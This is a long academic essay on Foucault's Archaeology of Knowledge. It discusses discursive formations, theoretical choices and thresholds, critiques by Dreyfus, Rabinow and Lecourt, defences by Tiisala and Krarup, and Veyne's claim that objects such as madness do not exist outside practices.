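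Foucault makes a better case with grammar. *The Order of Things* had found four "theoretical schemata" behind the grammars of the period, which he called attribution, articulation, designation and derivation. Roughly, they concern how a sentence affirms something, how words divide up what is affirmed, how words came to name things, and how their forms and meanings later changed. The schemata mark points on which grammarians had to take a position, rather than concepts they used. The view that every verb contains the logician's "is" and the view that a verb names an action are rival accounts of attribution. The idea that sounds once had an expressive value of their own belongs to designation. Grammarians could disagree on either point and still be answering the same question.

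Foucault calls this level "preconceptual". Its rules operate in discourse itself, with a "uniform anonymity", on everybody who sets out to speak in a given field. He rejects the idea that the preconceptual is a vague intuition in somebody's mind or a timeless ideal that concepts approach. He doesn't assume that the rules of one field hold in others, so historians have to work them out for each discourse and can then compare the results.

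### Two theories of value

Foucault uses the word "strategy" for a theory or theme that a discourse makes possible, without implying that anybody has a plan. His examples include the eighteenth-century theme of an original language from which all others descend, the nineteenth-century theory that the Indo-European languages are related, and the Physiocrats' account of how wealth circulates from the land.

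The Physiocrats and their opponents, the Utilitarists, shared concepts about money and prices but reached opposed theories of value. Balibar (2015), in *Quasi-Transcendentals*, reads *The Order of Things* as presenting a choice between founding value in the productivity of nature and founding it in utility. Suppose a farmer exchanges a sack of wheat for some cloth. A Physiocrat would say that the wealth existed before the exchange, because the land had yielded more grain than the farmer used up in growing it, and that the exchange only moves this wealth to somebody else. A Utilitarist would say that the exchange creates value, because each party wants what he receives more than what he gives up.

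Foucault calls the place where such theories diverge a *point of diffraction*, which must meet three conditions. The two elements must be incompatible, so that nobody can use both in the same line of argument without contradiction. They must also be equivalent, meaning that the same rules form both and they stand as alternatives, an "either … or", even if one appears later or finds fewer supporters. And each must start a coherent series of further objects, concepts and kinds of statement. The Physiocrats' choice, for instance, led them to the "net product", the surplus left after the costs of cultivation, which according to Foucault appears in no other theory of the time.

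Balibar traces the point of diffraction back to what Foucault called a "point of heresy" in 1966. The Greek *hairesis* means a choice, and early theologians applied the word to people who chose one side of a doctrine that the Church wanted to hold together, such as Christ's being both divine and human. In *The Order of Things* there is a point of heresy between those who regarded money as a sign and those who regarded it as a commodity, although both defined it as a pledge. Another separates Linnaeus's system of classification from Buffon's method. Balibar thinks readers who leave out these conflicts misunderstand Foucault's account of a period's knowledge, because they picture everyone in the period as agreeing. He is right, and that picture has encouraged much bad criticism. The idea of a point of diffraction also allows one side to be correct.

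### Theories that nobody put forward

The rules for forming objects, ways of speaking and concepts would allow more theories than anyone has proposed. Foucault therefore looks for what limits the choice, and finds part of the answer in neighbouring discourses. A discourse may serve as a model for others, apply a more general discourse, resemble another or define itself against it. In the analysis of wealth, for example, the choice to treat coins as signs was connected with the field's position alongside the theory of language and the general theory of signs. Psychiatry and organic medicine were hardly distinct before the end of the eighteenth century, but then began to define themselves against each other.

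For this reason Foucault calls a discursive formation "essentially incomplete". If people take it up again alongside different discourses, it may yield something new, as he thinks could happen with the grammar of Port-Royal or the taxonomy of Linnaeus. Webb explains that the discourse would have changed along with its exclusions, rather than revealing content that had been hidden in it.

Another part of the answer is the *non-discursive practices* to which a discourse is related, such as institutions, economic processes and political acts. General grammar had a role in teaching. The analysis of wealth had a role in governments' economic decisions, in political struggles, and in the daily business of early capitalism, which people carried on with very little theory.

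Foucault also asks who owns a discourse. Ownership here means the right to speak, the ability to understand, access to what others have already written, and the capacity to turn the discourse into decisions and institutions. In European societies since the sixteenth century, only a particular group has owned economic discourse. A day labourer in 1760 might have thought that the value of wheat comes from the effort of those who harvest it. Even if the concepts of his day allowed him to state this theory, it could have left no trace, because he had not read the treatises and no minister would have asked his opinion.

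The last influence Foucault mentions is desire. A discourse can be a place for fantasy, symbols, the forbidden or substitute satisfaction. He suggests that this is true of discourses on wealth, language and nature as well as poetry, but he gives no example.

Foucault treats the uses of a discourse, its owners and its relation to desire as "formative elements", not as interference with a pure economics that would have emerged if merchants had not had interests. Without these elements, there would have been no analysis of wealth to distort. He also denies that the theories are interests in disguise, with the Physiocrats speaking for a bourgeoisie that had bought land and the Utilitarists for one that lived by trade. Webb remarks that a historian who stops at these interests has stopped too soon. Foucault's two positions are compatible if interests help to select a theory without supplying its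 contents. A landowner who wants to defend his rents may have good reason to welcome the doctrine of the net product, but he could not work out how to define the net product from that desire alone.

The absent theories raise a more serious difficulty. To show that a discourse excluded a theory, a historian must first show that the rules of the discourse allowed that theory, and Foucault doesn't do this for a single case. I could easily invent my example of the labourer because there is nothing to check it against.

 

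### How the levels limit one another

Foucault admits that he has little to offer on theories. He says that a different level was the hardest in each of his earlier books. The discourse he studied in *History of Madness* had few concepts, and its theoretical choices were easy to locate, so the difficulty was its tangle of objects. In *The Birth of the Clinic* the problem was the doctor's ways of speaking, and in *The Order of Things* it was the networks of concepts. In that last book he located the choice between Physiocrats and Utilitarists but barely touched on how it was formed, and he postponed a full study of such choices. Theories are therefore the only one of the four levels for which he had a sketch rather than a long historical study.

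The levels also depend on one another. The objects of eighteenth-century natural history were visible surfaces whose characters a naturalist could compare. The naturalist therefore had to describe a plant's shape according to a code, rather than decipher it as a sign carrying a message. This way of describing ruled out some ways of connecting statements, such as commentary on a sacred text, and called for others, such as entering similar descriptions in a table. The code and the table limited which theories of nature a writer could hold.

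The choice of a theory also affects which concepts are formed. By choosing their theory, the Physiocrats used some of the existing rules for forming concepts and not others, and so arrived at the concept of net product. They did not change the rules themselves. Webb denies that this two-way influence is a confusion, because he understands a rule here as a regularity that emerges from the elements it governs rather than a condition fixed in advance.

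Foucault thinks a discourse is more than talk, because it also changes institutions. Clinical medicine is one of the clearest examples. When it brought the hospital into relation with the laboratory, the hospital had to change, including its regulations, the standing of its doctors and the purpose of their observations.

### The territory around a science

In the chapter "Science and Knowledge", Foucault denies that archaeology describes sciences or failed sciences. Clinical medicine was not a science by the standards of chemistry or physiology, since it included prescriptions, loosely organised observations and hospital rules. But it was regularly connected with those sciences and gave rise to morbid anatomy, the study of diseased organs. He thinks it would be presumptuous to call morbid anatomy a false science. Natural history was not an early form of biology either, since it left out contemporary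 work on reflex movement, germs and growth, all of which later mattered to biologists.

Archaeology describes *savoir*, whether or not it is scientific. Foucault calls the area it covers an *archaeological territory*, which includes much that no scientist would accept. Diderot's dialogue *D'Alembert's Dream* contains remarks on the development of species that might anticipate a later truth. They were not part of the science of natural history, because Diderot did not construct them as that science required. But they belong to its territory if they follow the same rules of formation as the work of Linnaeus or Buffon. So does *Telliamed*, in which Benoît de Maillet has an Indian philosopher explain how the sea once covered the earth. Foucault also looks for *savoir* in stories, institutional regulations and political decisions.

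Webb mentions a later case, the philosopher Michel Serres's finding that Émile Zola's novels express the principles of thermodynamics. Under Foucault's proviso about rules, a shared vocabulary would not be enough to put a novel in the same territory as a physicist's book, because a novelist can borrow talk of heat and engines as decoration.

The place of a science within its territory varies. Before 1800, medical writing was only a small part of what people knew about madness, but in the nineteenth century psychopathology served as the model and had the authority to decide. Foucault also considers territories with no science at their centre. He suggests an archaeology of sexuality that would study a system of prohibitions and values, and one of painting that would find a discursive practice in the painter's techniques. His archaeology of politics would look for knowledge in struggles, decisions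 and tactics, without treating them as applications of a theory worked out beforehand.

### Four thresholds

Foucault describes four thresholds that a discursive formation may cross. It crosses the *threshold of positivity* when a single system for forming statements begins to operate, making the practice distinct from others. It crosses the *threshold of epistemologization* when some of its statements are put forward as standards of verification and coherence, whether or not they succeed, and begin to serve as a model for the rest or a basis for criticizing them. It reaches the *threshold of scientificity* when its statements also meet formal criteria for constructing propositions, and the *threshold of formalization* when it can define its own axioms, its elements and the transformations it allows.

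These thresholds are not stages of growth that every body of knowledge passes through in turn. Economic discourse crossed the threshold of positivity in the seventeenth century, at about the time of mercantilism, the doctrine that a state grows rich by running a trade surplus. It crossed the threshold of epistemologization with John Locke and Richard Cantillon, around the end of that century or the start of the next. In the nineteenth century, with David Ricardo, it acquired a new positivity and a new epistemological form at the same time. Psychopathology had long existed as a practice before Pinel, Heinroth and Esquirol epistemologized it.

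Foucault answers the Cercle d'épistémologie's question about the two kinds of rupture by saying that they involve different thresholds. When natural history gave way to biology at the time of Georges Cuvier, the system for forming statements changed. Claude Bernard's experimental medicine and Louis Pasteur's microbiology changed what counted as scientific in anatomy and physiology but left the discursive formation of clinical medicine in place. Foucault says that the theory of evolution likewise changed the standards of biology without changing the positivity that dated from Cuvier. This claim would surprise many biologists, and he offers no argument for it in the chapter.

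Mathematics is the exception, perhaps the only one, because it crossed all four thresholds at once. Historians have often taken it as the model for every science and so looked for a single founding moment in each. Foucault considers it a bad example. According to Kingston University's synopsis of his 1968 reply to the Cercle, he had called it a limit-case and recommended "intermediate" sciences such as biology, political economy and linguistics instead. In the same reply, he distinguishes the rules a statement has to satisfy to belong to a science from the conditions that allowed the science to exist at a certain date. Historians have to turn to *savoir* to find those conditions.

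Sabot (2009), in *Archéologie du savoir et histoire des sciences*, takes this as the point where Foucault leaves Bachelard, who measured a science's past by its finished form. Sabot thinks this approach strengthened the idea of progress, despite Bachelard's interest in ruptures. Lecourt adds that Bachelard traced the errors that block a science to the scientist's own psychology, his "libido". Foucault instead examines the mass of earlier beliefs and practices in its own right. In his 1968 reply he called discursive formations "epistemologically neutral", meaning that the distinction between scientific and unscientific does not help to characterise them. Sabot describes the result as a form of relativism, in which truth is an effect of how a period arranges its knowledge. The neutrality alone does not commit Foucault to relativism, because a historian can leave out whether a doctrine was true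 without holding that there is no answer.

### Ideology inside science

Kingston University's synopsis cites Foucault's biographer David Macey, who says that the Marxist philosophers Louis Althusser and Balibar, his student, hoped *The Order of Things* would help to provide a general theory of ideology. Marxists use "ideology" to mean, roughly, the ideas that help maintain a society's arrangements, and its ruling class in particular. In a common view, ideology and science are opposed, so that more of one means less of the other.

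Foucault argues that a discourse can be both ideological and scientific. Few discourses, he says, have given ideology as much room as clinical medicine and political economy, but this is not enough reason to treat everything in them as wrong. He grants that, broadly speaking, political economy served the bourgeoisie, which made it for its own use and left marks on its concepts. But a more exact account would have to show which objects, concepts and theoretical choices political economy formed, and how it worked among other practices. Ideology takes hold where a science sits within a wider *savoir*, structures some of that *savoir*'s objects and gives it validity. It does not depend on what scientists privately believe, or only on how others use their results.

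Contradictions and gaps in a theory may indicate where ideology is operating, but removing them doesn't necessarily remove the ideology. Suppose an economist corrects an error in the theory of rent. Economics may still treat land, labour and capital as its natural objects, and governments may still consult it for the same purposes. Anyone who wants to change the discipline's ideological role would have to examine how it forms its objects and concepts. A search for hidden philosophical assumptions would miss that process.

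Webb compares this with Althusser, who did not treat science and ideology as mutually exclusive either. But Althusser thought that a science takes over concepts already in circulation and corrects at least some of their errors. Foucault relies less on this power of correction. Lecourt welcomes Foucault's emphasis on rules embodied in institutions, and finds in the book displaced versions of concepts from historical materialism. This is Marx's theory that the way a society produces its goods shapes its institutions and ideas. Lecourt thinks that Foucault only partly succeeds in explaining the material existence of discourse, and that only historical materialism could solve the remaining difficulties. His criticism is partly fair, because Foucault lists non-discursive practices without saying how they are related or which matter most.

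The thesis itself does not depend on such a theory, because it requires only cases in which a discourse serves an interest and is also right about something. Foucault goes further when he adds that the role of ideology does not diminish as rigour increases and error disappears. His argument supports only the weaker claim he made just before, that a discourse does not *necessarily* undo its ties to ideology by correcting itself. To defend the stronger claim, he would have to explain how to tell whether ideology's role in a science had grown or shrunk, and he never defines ideology precisely enough for that.

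## The methodological reading and the dispute over rules

Foucault's claim that discourses form their objects can be read as a claim about method. On this reading, an archaeologist describes how people came to be able to name, classify and argue about something, without taking a position on whether it exists. The American philosopher Gary Gutting defended a reading of this kind in 1989. According to Tiisala's *Keeping It Implicit* (2015), Gutting took *The Archaeology of Knowledge* to be a treatise on how to carry out one type of analysis in the history of thought, and denied that Foucault was looking for the necessary preconditions of knowledge.

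The methodological reading fits Foucault's concession that a history of the referent is possible, and it allows people who disagree about the referent to accept the same archaeology. One historian might think that the killers whom doctors diagnosed with homicidal monomania had a real psychosis, badly described, and another that they had no illness in common. Both can accept the same account of how courts came to ask doctors about motiveless killings. The reading also makes Foucault's boldest sentences easier to believe. When he writes that an object does not exist before its conditions do, he means, on this reading, that before a certain date nobody could have made theft a topic of diagnosis, although there were plenty of thieves. This claim is modest but not trivial, since historians often assume that earlier doctors could have asked whether theft was a sign of illness and failed to.

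Foucault calls the rules of a discursive practice its *historical a priori*. Kant had used "a priori" for conditions that any possible experience must meet, and had looked for them in the knowing subject. Philosophers call this kind of inquiry transcendental. Foucault's conditions belong to particular periods and change over time. Webb suggests that Foucault wanted to avoid transcendental inquiry altogether, though many readers think he kept it and only removed the subject. Webb traces the historical a priori to Bachelard, Cavaillès and Michel Serres, who in different ways held that mathematics is historical even in its formal basis. A definition of "function", for example, settles which proofs about functions are valid, yet mathematicians have changed the definition several times. If rules in mathematics can be both binding and historical, so can the rules of psychiatry.

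### Contradictions as a way in

Krarup (2021), in *Archaeological Methodology*, thinks Foucault called his work archaeology rather than history because of Georges Dumézil, a scholar of Indo-European myth who had helped him get a post in Sweden in the 1950s. Dumézil spoke of an "archaeology of representations" and took comparative linguistics as his model. English has an *f* where Latin has a *p* in "father" and *pater*, "fish" and *piscis*, and "foot" and *pes*. One such pair could be an accident, but a series points to a common descent. German also has the *f*, so the sound must have changed before German and English separated. No document records the change, and linguists infer it from the comparison. Dumézil compared myths in a similar way, and warned against correcting a myth that contradicts itself, because the contradiction may be what organises it.

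Foucault treats contradictory statements in the same way. Linnaeus held that species are fixed, while Buffon and Diderot thought that they had changed. Both sides described living things by the visible form, size, number and arrangement of their organs. Naturalists who selected a few of these features could draw up a table with a definite number of squares, which settled the order of species in advance. Those who described the whole organism got open-ended groups of related kinds, with room for new forms close to the old ones. Foucault traces each theory to one of these ways of describing, and does not look for deeper beliefs that the two sides shared or a wider quarrel between religion and science behind their disagreement.

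Krarup calls such a common source a "problem", meaning a question that people keep answering in new ways without settling it. One of his models is Althusser's account of how Marx read the classical economists. They asked what labour, the activity, is worth, but answered by giving the price of labour as something workers sell. They sometimes made this slip within a single sentence, and from it Marx identified a difficulty they could not state. Krarup therefore sees the rules of a discourse as a system for producing differences, and people can follow them without agreeing on anything.

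This gives an archaeologist a place to start, which Foucault's lists of relations did not. The archaeologist looks for a dispute and asks what both sides needed in order to have it. Krarup acknowledges that *The Archaeology of Knowledge* never discusses "problems" systematically, and he assembles the notion from the whole of Foucault's career. The notion also carries a risk, because any two opposed statements will answer the same question if one words the question broadly enough. The case of Linnaeus and Buffon avoids this risk, since a reader can check in their books how each described a plant or an animal.

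### Perversion as a disease of an instinct

If archaeology is a method, people other than Foucault should be able to use it. The American philosopher Arnold Davidson did so in *The Emergence of Sexuality* (2001), which includes a study of how sexual perversion became an object of psychiatry. He asks how doctors came to regard certain behaviour as an illness, and what kind of illness they took it to be, without denying that people behaved in these ways before the nineteenth century.

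According to Biswas Mellamphy (2005), Davidson found that doctors at first understood perversion as a disease of the reproductive or genital organs, and later as a "pure functional deviation" with no necessary basis in those organs. Davidson places a stage in between, when psychiatrists spoke of a disordered sexual instinct but expected to trace the disorder to the brain. Another review of the book, Metapsychology's *The Emergence of Sexuality*, describes this as part of a wider decline of pathological anatomy in psychiatry, which also affected the study of hysteria.

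One can't call a function disturbed without an idea of what it is for. Psychiatrists took the natural purpose of the sexual instinct to be reproduction, which let them put sadism, masochism, fetishism and desire for one's own sex in a single class of disease. These have little in common as acts, but each seemed to turn the instinct away from that purpose. A doctor who was still looking for a lesion would have had no reason to group them.

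Davidson calls a framework of this kind a "style of reasoning", a term he takes from the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking. Mazaleigue-Labaste (2007), in *Sexualité et perversion*, explains it as a coherent network of concepts, linked by definite rules, that determines which statements can be true or false at all. For example, the statement that a man is a pervert although his organs and brain are healthy would have made little sense to a doctor who equated disease with damaged tissue. A psychiatrist of the 1890s could have examined the man and disputed the statement. Davidson points out that the word alone does not identify the concept, because Augustine also wrote of perversion. Augustine was concerned with a will that turns towards evil, and the psychiatrist with an instinct that does not work properly.

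The study shows the method working well on a narrow target. Davidson names the concept that changed, says what the change allowed doctors to do, and cites texts that others can check. Mazaleigue-Labaste admires the result but thinks problems with Davidson's method and chronology weaken it. Davidson's rules connect concepts with one another, while Foucault's account of criminality connected concepts with courts, police files and hospitals. Davidson's success is therefore better evidence for the conceptual half of archaeology than for the institutional half.

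### Do the rules describe or govern?

The best-known criticism of archaeology comes from *Michel Foucault: Beyond Structuralism and Hermeneutics* (1982), by two Americans, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Paul Rabinow. They think Foucault's historical studies of labour, language and life make an extremely convincing case that what counts as an object depends, in regular ways, on discursive practices, but they object to what he says about the rules.

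An archaeologist finds a rule by reading many statements and noticing a regularity. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists who discuss a crime, for instance, regularly look into the family of the accused. Understood this way, the rule only summarizes what they wrote. But Foucault also says that a system of formation "makes possible and governs" what appears in a discourse, and that even the most banal statement sets a whole group of rules to work. Dreyfus and Rabinow reply that a summary of what people wrote cannot be what made them write it. Similarly, an accurate timetable drawn up by watching a station for a month does not make the trains run.

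Foucault had already rejected the usual explanations of how a rule gets its force. He denies that speakers have these rules in their minds, even unconsciously, and that institutions or economic relations simply impose them on a discourse from outside. Dreyfus and Rabinow therefore consider the comparison with grammar, since people also conform to grammatical rules that they could not state. Linguists and philosophers have explained this in two ways. On Noam Chomsky's account, the rules are built into the brain, and neurons produce the conformity. On the account that Dreyfus and Rabinow find in Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, social practices produce it. People learn to speak correctly by growing up among others who do, and the rules in grammar books are approximations that teachers and linguists wrote down afterwards.

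Dreyfus and Rabinow argue that Foucault cannot base his rules on the brain, because the rules change from one period to the next. Nor can he base them on social practices, because he holds that discursive relations determine how institutions, techniques and economic processes affect a discourse. This leaves him explaining the regularity of discourse by that same regularity, which they call the "strange notion of regularities which regulate themselves". They advise him to describe this regularity without trying to explain it.

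Foucault had sometimes promised more than an explanation. Dreyfus and Rabinow point out that in his 1968 reply to the Cercle d'épistémologie, he wanted to show why a statement could not have been other than it was. No archaeologist has shown this about any statement, and that aim conflicts with *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, where the rules allow more theories than anyone put forward.

### Where the archaeologist stands

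Dreyfus and Rabinow also think Foucault leaves himself no position from which to speak. He sets aside both the truth and the meaning of the statements he studies, treating them as events whose distribution he can map. Yet he presumably wants his own description to be accurate, which brings truth back in. If he stood outside every framework in which words make sense, his own words would not make sense either.

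They add that, in practice, an archaeologist has to decide when two utterances are the same statement. A doctor in 1650 and a doctor in 1850 may both write that a patient is melancholic and mean different things by it, while two others may use different words for the same diagnosis. Nobody can sort these cases without understanding what the doctors were arguing about. The archaeologist must therefore take part in the discourse enough to follow it, while claiming to be a detached spectator.

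The complaint about truth is the weaker of the two. A historian of astrology can leave open whether the planets influence anybody's life and still say true or false things about what astrologers wrote, because the historian suspends judgment only on the astrologers' claims. But the complaint about meaning is sound. Foucault may refuse to look for a secret message behind a text, but he still has to interpret it to understand its ordinary sense. A pure description from outside is therefore not possible, and the methodological reading is stronger if it doesn't depend on one.

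Dreyfus and Rabinow think Foucault has fallen back into the trap he had found in the human sciences. In their view, discourse now has the double role that "man" had there, as both a set of historical facts and the condition for those facts to occur. They see the historical a priori as a return to this trap, whereas Webb sees it as Foucault's way out. Much depends on how strong a notion of "condition" one uses. A railway is a condition for commuting, but it is still an ordinary historical fact. If access to prisoners and a medical questionnaire were conditions for diagnosing theft in that sense, it is not puzzling that they were also facts. Foucault gets into trouble when he suggests that his rules are conditions of some higher kind.

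Foucault recognises a limit to his detachment. He says we cannot describe our own *archive*, his word for the general system by which statements form and change, because we speak from within its rules. Archaeology works best on discourses that have only recently stopped being ours.

### The missing clutch

Dreyfus and Rabinow blame Foucault for making discourse independent of social practices. Lecourt had made nearly the opposite complaint long before them, in 1970. He credits Foucault with seeing that discourse is not independent of social practices, but says that Foucault never explains the connection. Lecourt calls this missing link *embrayage*, the word for the clutch that connects an engine to its gears.

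One of Lecourt's examples is the change in doctors' status when public health became an economic norm, which Foucault introduces with the words "we also know". Lecourt objects to the phrase because Foucault gives no way to find out how an economic norm changed who could speak as a doctor. Elsewhere Foucault says that the relations that form an object hold between institutions, economic processes, patterns of behaviour, norms, techniques and types of classification. Lecourt calls this an amalgam, with no principle for deciding which of them determines which.

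Lecourt's own principle is class. He discusses a passage in which Foucault says that the rules for forming Marx's concept of surplus value were already at work in David Ricardo's economics, although in Marx the concept also belongs to a new discursive practice. According to Lecourt, the practice was new because Marx looked at the economy from the standpoint of the proletariat, which archaeology cannot take into account.

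His remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis, because he admits that the Marxist scheme, in which the economy determines ideas "in the last instance", is itself still descriptive and that nobody has worked out the mechanism. A reader can reject the remedy and still want to know how the economy changed the doctor's position.

### Rules that nobody states

Tiisala defends Foucault against Dreyfus and Rabinow. He agrees with them that Foucault's rules must both go unrecognised by the speakers and have real effects, but he denies that these demands conflict.

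Foucault took some time to reach this view. In an unpublished manuscript from 1967, which Tiisala consulted in Paris, he describes *savoir* as a network of assertions that determine which scientific statements are possible. This would defeat his purpose, because people could hardly fail to notice rules they had put into words. In the published book he says instead that the rules are never given in a formulation, and that no single statement expresses them. Tiisala calls this change a pragmatist turn because Foucault now explains thought by what people are able to do. Tiisala concedes that Foucault never argued for it adequately, and supplies an argument drawn from other philosophers.

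The argument begins with a regress that Kant noticed and that Wittgenstein and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars took up. Suppose an asylum has a written rule that doctors may admit only dangerous patients. A doctor must decide whether a particular man is dangerous. A second rule might say that anyone who has threatened another person is dangerous, but then the doctor must decide what counts as a threat, and a third rule would raise the same kind of problem. At some point he has to apply a rule without consulting another one. Reasoning therefore cannot rest entirely on stated rules. The American philosopher Robert Brandom calls the view that it can "regulism".

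Brandom uses "regularism" for the view that a rule is only a pattern in what people do. This view might avoid the regress, but it can't account for mistakes. If the doctor admits a harmless man, an observer who records patterns can note an exception or redraw the pattern, but has no grounds for saying that the doctor made a mistake. Since doctors do make mistakes in applying their concepts, there must be standards that are neither written rules nor mere patterns. People learn these standards as a skill, through training in a shared practice, and the skill guides what they go on to say. The standards are therefore both implicit and able to have effects, as Foucault needed.

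Tiisala finds it odd that Dreyfus and Rabinow overlooked this possibility, since Dreyfus had long championed practical know-how. He suspects they thought Foucault could not appeal to it because he gave discursive relations priority over everything else. Tiisala answers that Foucault uses "discursive" in a broad sense and a narrow one. A warder who locks a cell is not making a statement, so his act is non-discursive in the narrow sense. But it is discursive in the broad sense, as all social practices are, because it involves concepts, here those of a prisoner and an escape. The priority of discourse then means little more than that people act on what they take to be true.

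This answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not show that any particular rule an archaeologist writes down is one of these implicit standards, because the regress proves only that some must exist. To tell a standard from a mere pattern, one would have to look at how people treat those who depart from it. Foucault gives a good example in his 1970 inaugural lecture, included in the English translation of the book, when he says that Gregor Mendel's account of heredity was true but biologists ignored it because his methods and objects were foreign to the biology of his day. Their silence is evidence of a standard. The chapter on the formation of objects offers no comparable evidence, such as a court sending back a report because the doctor had left out the patient's family history, or colleagues ridiculing a psychiatrist for ignoring it.

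Tiisala's defence also has drawbacks. Implicit standards have their effects through training and correction, so their force comes from teachers, examiners, colleagues and judges. This is close to the explanation by social practices that Dreyfus and Rabinow had already recommended. The warder's concepts help to explain why he locks the cell but not why anybody built the prison, so Lecourt can still ask why medical schools and courts began to train and correct people differently around 1800.

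### From archaeology to genealogy

In the 1970s Foucault turned to *genealogy*, a term he took from Friedrich Nietzsche. Archaeology describes a form of thought, while genealogy traces the practices and struggles that gave rise to it, and so shows that it was not inevitable. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) examines how prisons, schools, armies and hospitals came to watch, train and rank people. It centres on relations of power, whereas the 1969 book had done little more than list non-discursive practices. In the earlier book "strategy" had meant a theory, but now it also covered ways of acting on people. According to Dreyfus and Rabinow, Foucault also stopped posing as a detached spectator and accepted that an investigator belongs to the practices he studies.

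They think the failure of archaeology explains the change. Krarup disagrees, saying that no insoluble dilemma forced Foucault to give the method up. Some critics cite a passage in which Foucault seems to admit that archaeology turns history into a series of frozen pictures. Krarup shows that Foucault is stating an objection there and that he answers it in the rest of the chapter.

He also argues that *Discipline and Punish* is an archaeology, because Foucault organises it around problems. Ancient societies had to let many people see a few things, as in a temple or a theatre, while modern societies wanted a few people to see many. Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison in which one guard could watch every cell, was one solution. The problem also produced contradictory answers. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the French argued over whether to pay convicts wages. Wages seemed necessary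 to turn them into moral workers but also seemed to defeat the purpose of punishment.

Foucault's later remarks support Krarup on the continuity. In 1984 he still said that critique must be archaeological in its method. *Overcoming "The Present Limits of the Necessary"*, by Tiisala, argues that this critique still aims at the unconscious level of thought that archaeology had studied. Even Dreyfus and Rabinow say that the new method includes a type of archaeology, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But this continuity doesn't show that archaeology was sufficient on its own, since it may have survived because Foucault made up for what it lacked. Dreyfus and Rabinow report that when they discussed their book with him, he did not deny that in the mid-1960s he had been drawn away from social practices and into an almost exclusive concern with language.

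The dispute over convicts' wages shows how much of the objection remains. An archaeologist can explain why both positions made sense to the people who held them, and why neither side could dismiss the other. But the rules that made the argument possible did not decide it, so to explain why one side won in a given year, or why the French were building prisons at all, a historian has to study budgets, labour markets, ministries and revolts.

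## Whether the objects exist outside discourse

Many of Foucault's readers have wanted to settle whether the objects of a discourse exist. Some take him to mean that these objects do not exist apart from what people say and do. Others accept his histories but reject that conclusion.

The two sides often argue about different claims, because "the discourse forms the object" can be meant *conceptually*, *causally* or *constitutively*. All three claims are true of weeds. The conceptual claim is true because gardeners formed the concept of a weed, which a botanist can do without. The causal claim is true because gardeners, by digging and watering, cause dandelions to grow where there would otherwise have been few. The constitutive claim is true because a dandelion in a lawn is a weed only because somebody doesn't want it there, so gardeners' wishes are part of what makes it a weed, though nobody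 thinks they make it a plant.

### Why the gladiators stopped fighting

Paul Veyne, a historian of ancient Rome and a friend of Foucault's, defended the strong reading in his 1978 essay "Foucault Revolutionizes History". The essay appears in English in *Foucault and His Interlocutors* (Davidson, 1997).

Veyne begins by arguing that neither Christianity nor compassion explains why gladiator fights died out, by fits and starts, in the fourth century AD. The emperors were Christian by then, but Veyne, following the historian Georges Ville, says that Christians condemned all public shows. They condemned the theatre more than the arena, because indecency on stage tempted spectators to imitate it, yet the theatre flourished. Compassion doesn't explain the change because only a small minority had ever pitied the gladiators.

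Veyne's own explanation is that emperors began to govern differently. While they ruled with the senate, they treated the Roman people as a herdsman treats a flock he is moving along a road. He keeps the animals together, feeds them and wants them tough. Free bread therefore went to citizens and not to destitute slaves, and bloodshed in the arena was good training. In the fourth century the emperors stopped governing through the senatorial class and began to act as fathers of a childlike people, and they considered murder unfit entertainment for children. In Veyne's view, this paternal role led the emperors to adopt Christianity and also brought the fights to an end.

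Veyne argues that the two kinds of emperor dealt with different objects, first a flock-people and later a child-people. Each existed only in relation to a way of ruling, just as nobody is being guided unless somebody is guiding him. He denies that there was one thing, "the governed", to which the emperors took different attitudes, as a political historian might say. He had once made that mistake himself, when he explained bread and circuses by the relation between rulers and ruled. If that relation is the same everywhere, it can't explain why only Rome had bread and circuses. He concludes that "there are no things: there are only practices", and by a practice he means simply what people do.

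The example may suit the thesis too well. To be governed is to stand in a relation to a ruler, so we would expect a different way of ruling to make a different sort of subject. The essay also gives little evidence for its story. Veyne composes the herdsman's reasoning himself, in a long speech that he says a senator could have given.

### Material for madness

Veyne extends the thesis to madness, where it is much less obvious. He grants that there are brain cells arranged in certain ways, and sentences and gestures that an observer from Sirius might tell apart from other people's. He calls these the material for madness, but they are not yet madness, just as a block of stone is not a keystone until it has its place in a structure. He compares this material to matter as the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus described it, which is real without being any particular thing.

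When Veyne writes that madness does not exist, he is making the constitutive claim that without a certain practice there would be no such object as "the madman" for anybody to judge. He is not making the causal claim that society fabricates madness, although he thinks a society can certainly drive a person mad. Nor is he making the conceptual claim that different societies have had different concepts of it.

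Veyne also denies that this makes him a relativist. He thinks people in different periods were dealing with different objects, whereas a relativist thinks they held different opinions about the same object. He thinks historians can make true statements about each of these objects. Only statements about madness or the state *in general* are neither true nor false, like statements about the digestion of centaurs. He has no doubt that rockets aimed at Mars will get there, thanks to Newton's calculations.

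In Veyne's keystone example, the mason can't use just any block, because the stone has to be strong enough and roughly the right shape. If the material for madness likewise suits only some roles, it is less "faceless" than he says. Veyne challenges this view by asking why anyone would look at certain people's nerve cells rather than their fingerprints before a practice has picked those people out as mad. It is a good question, and doctors found an answer in at least one case.

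### "Let's suppose that madness does not exist"

When Veyne showed Foucault the essay, Foucault replied that he had never written that madness does not exist, but that one could write it. Phenomenologists said that madness exists but is not a thing. Foucault told Veyne that one should instead say that madness does not exist, but that this does not make it nothing.

Foucault had already tried out this formula in a lecture on 8 February 1978, published in *Security, Territory, Population*. He explained that in his studies of hospitals and prisons he had refused to start from a ready-made object, such as mental illness or delinquency. In his notes he put "does not exist" in inverted commas.

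A year later, in the lectures published as *The Birth of Biopolitics*, Foucault presented the idea as a decision about method. He had started by supposing that madness did not exist, rather than concluding this from a failed search through history, and then asked what historians could make of the events and practices that seemed to revolve around it. He proposed to treat the state, society and the sovereign in the same way. So far this fits the methodological reading, since supposing that something does not exist is different from asserting it.

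By the end of the same lecture, however, Foucault asserts that certain practices, once people connected them with a way of sorting statements into true and false, made things that do not exist "become something", although they still do not exist. His examples are madness, disease, delinquency and sexuality. He insists that these are neither errors nor illusions, because real practices mark them out.

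Foucault explains this best with the economy. Governments had long levied taxes and customs duties and regulated the price of grain, but they justified each measure separately, as a sovereign right, a custom, or a way to fill the treasury or prevent riots. From the middle of the eighteenth century, political economists linked these measures through mechanisms they regarded as natural, such as people moving to wherever wages are highest. They could now tell a minister that his policy was mistaken, not only that it was unjust. Foucault concludes that the economy does not exist as a thing, but that a government can still be right or wrong about it.

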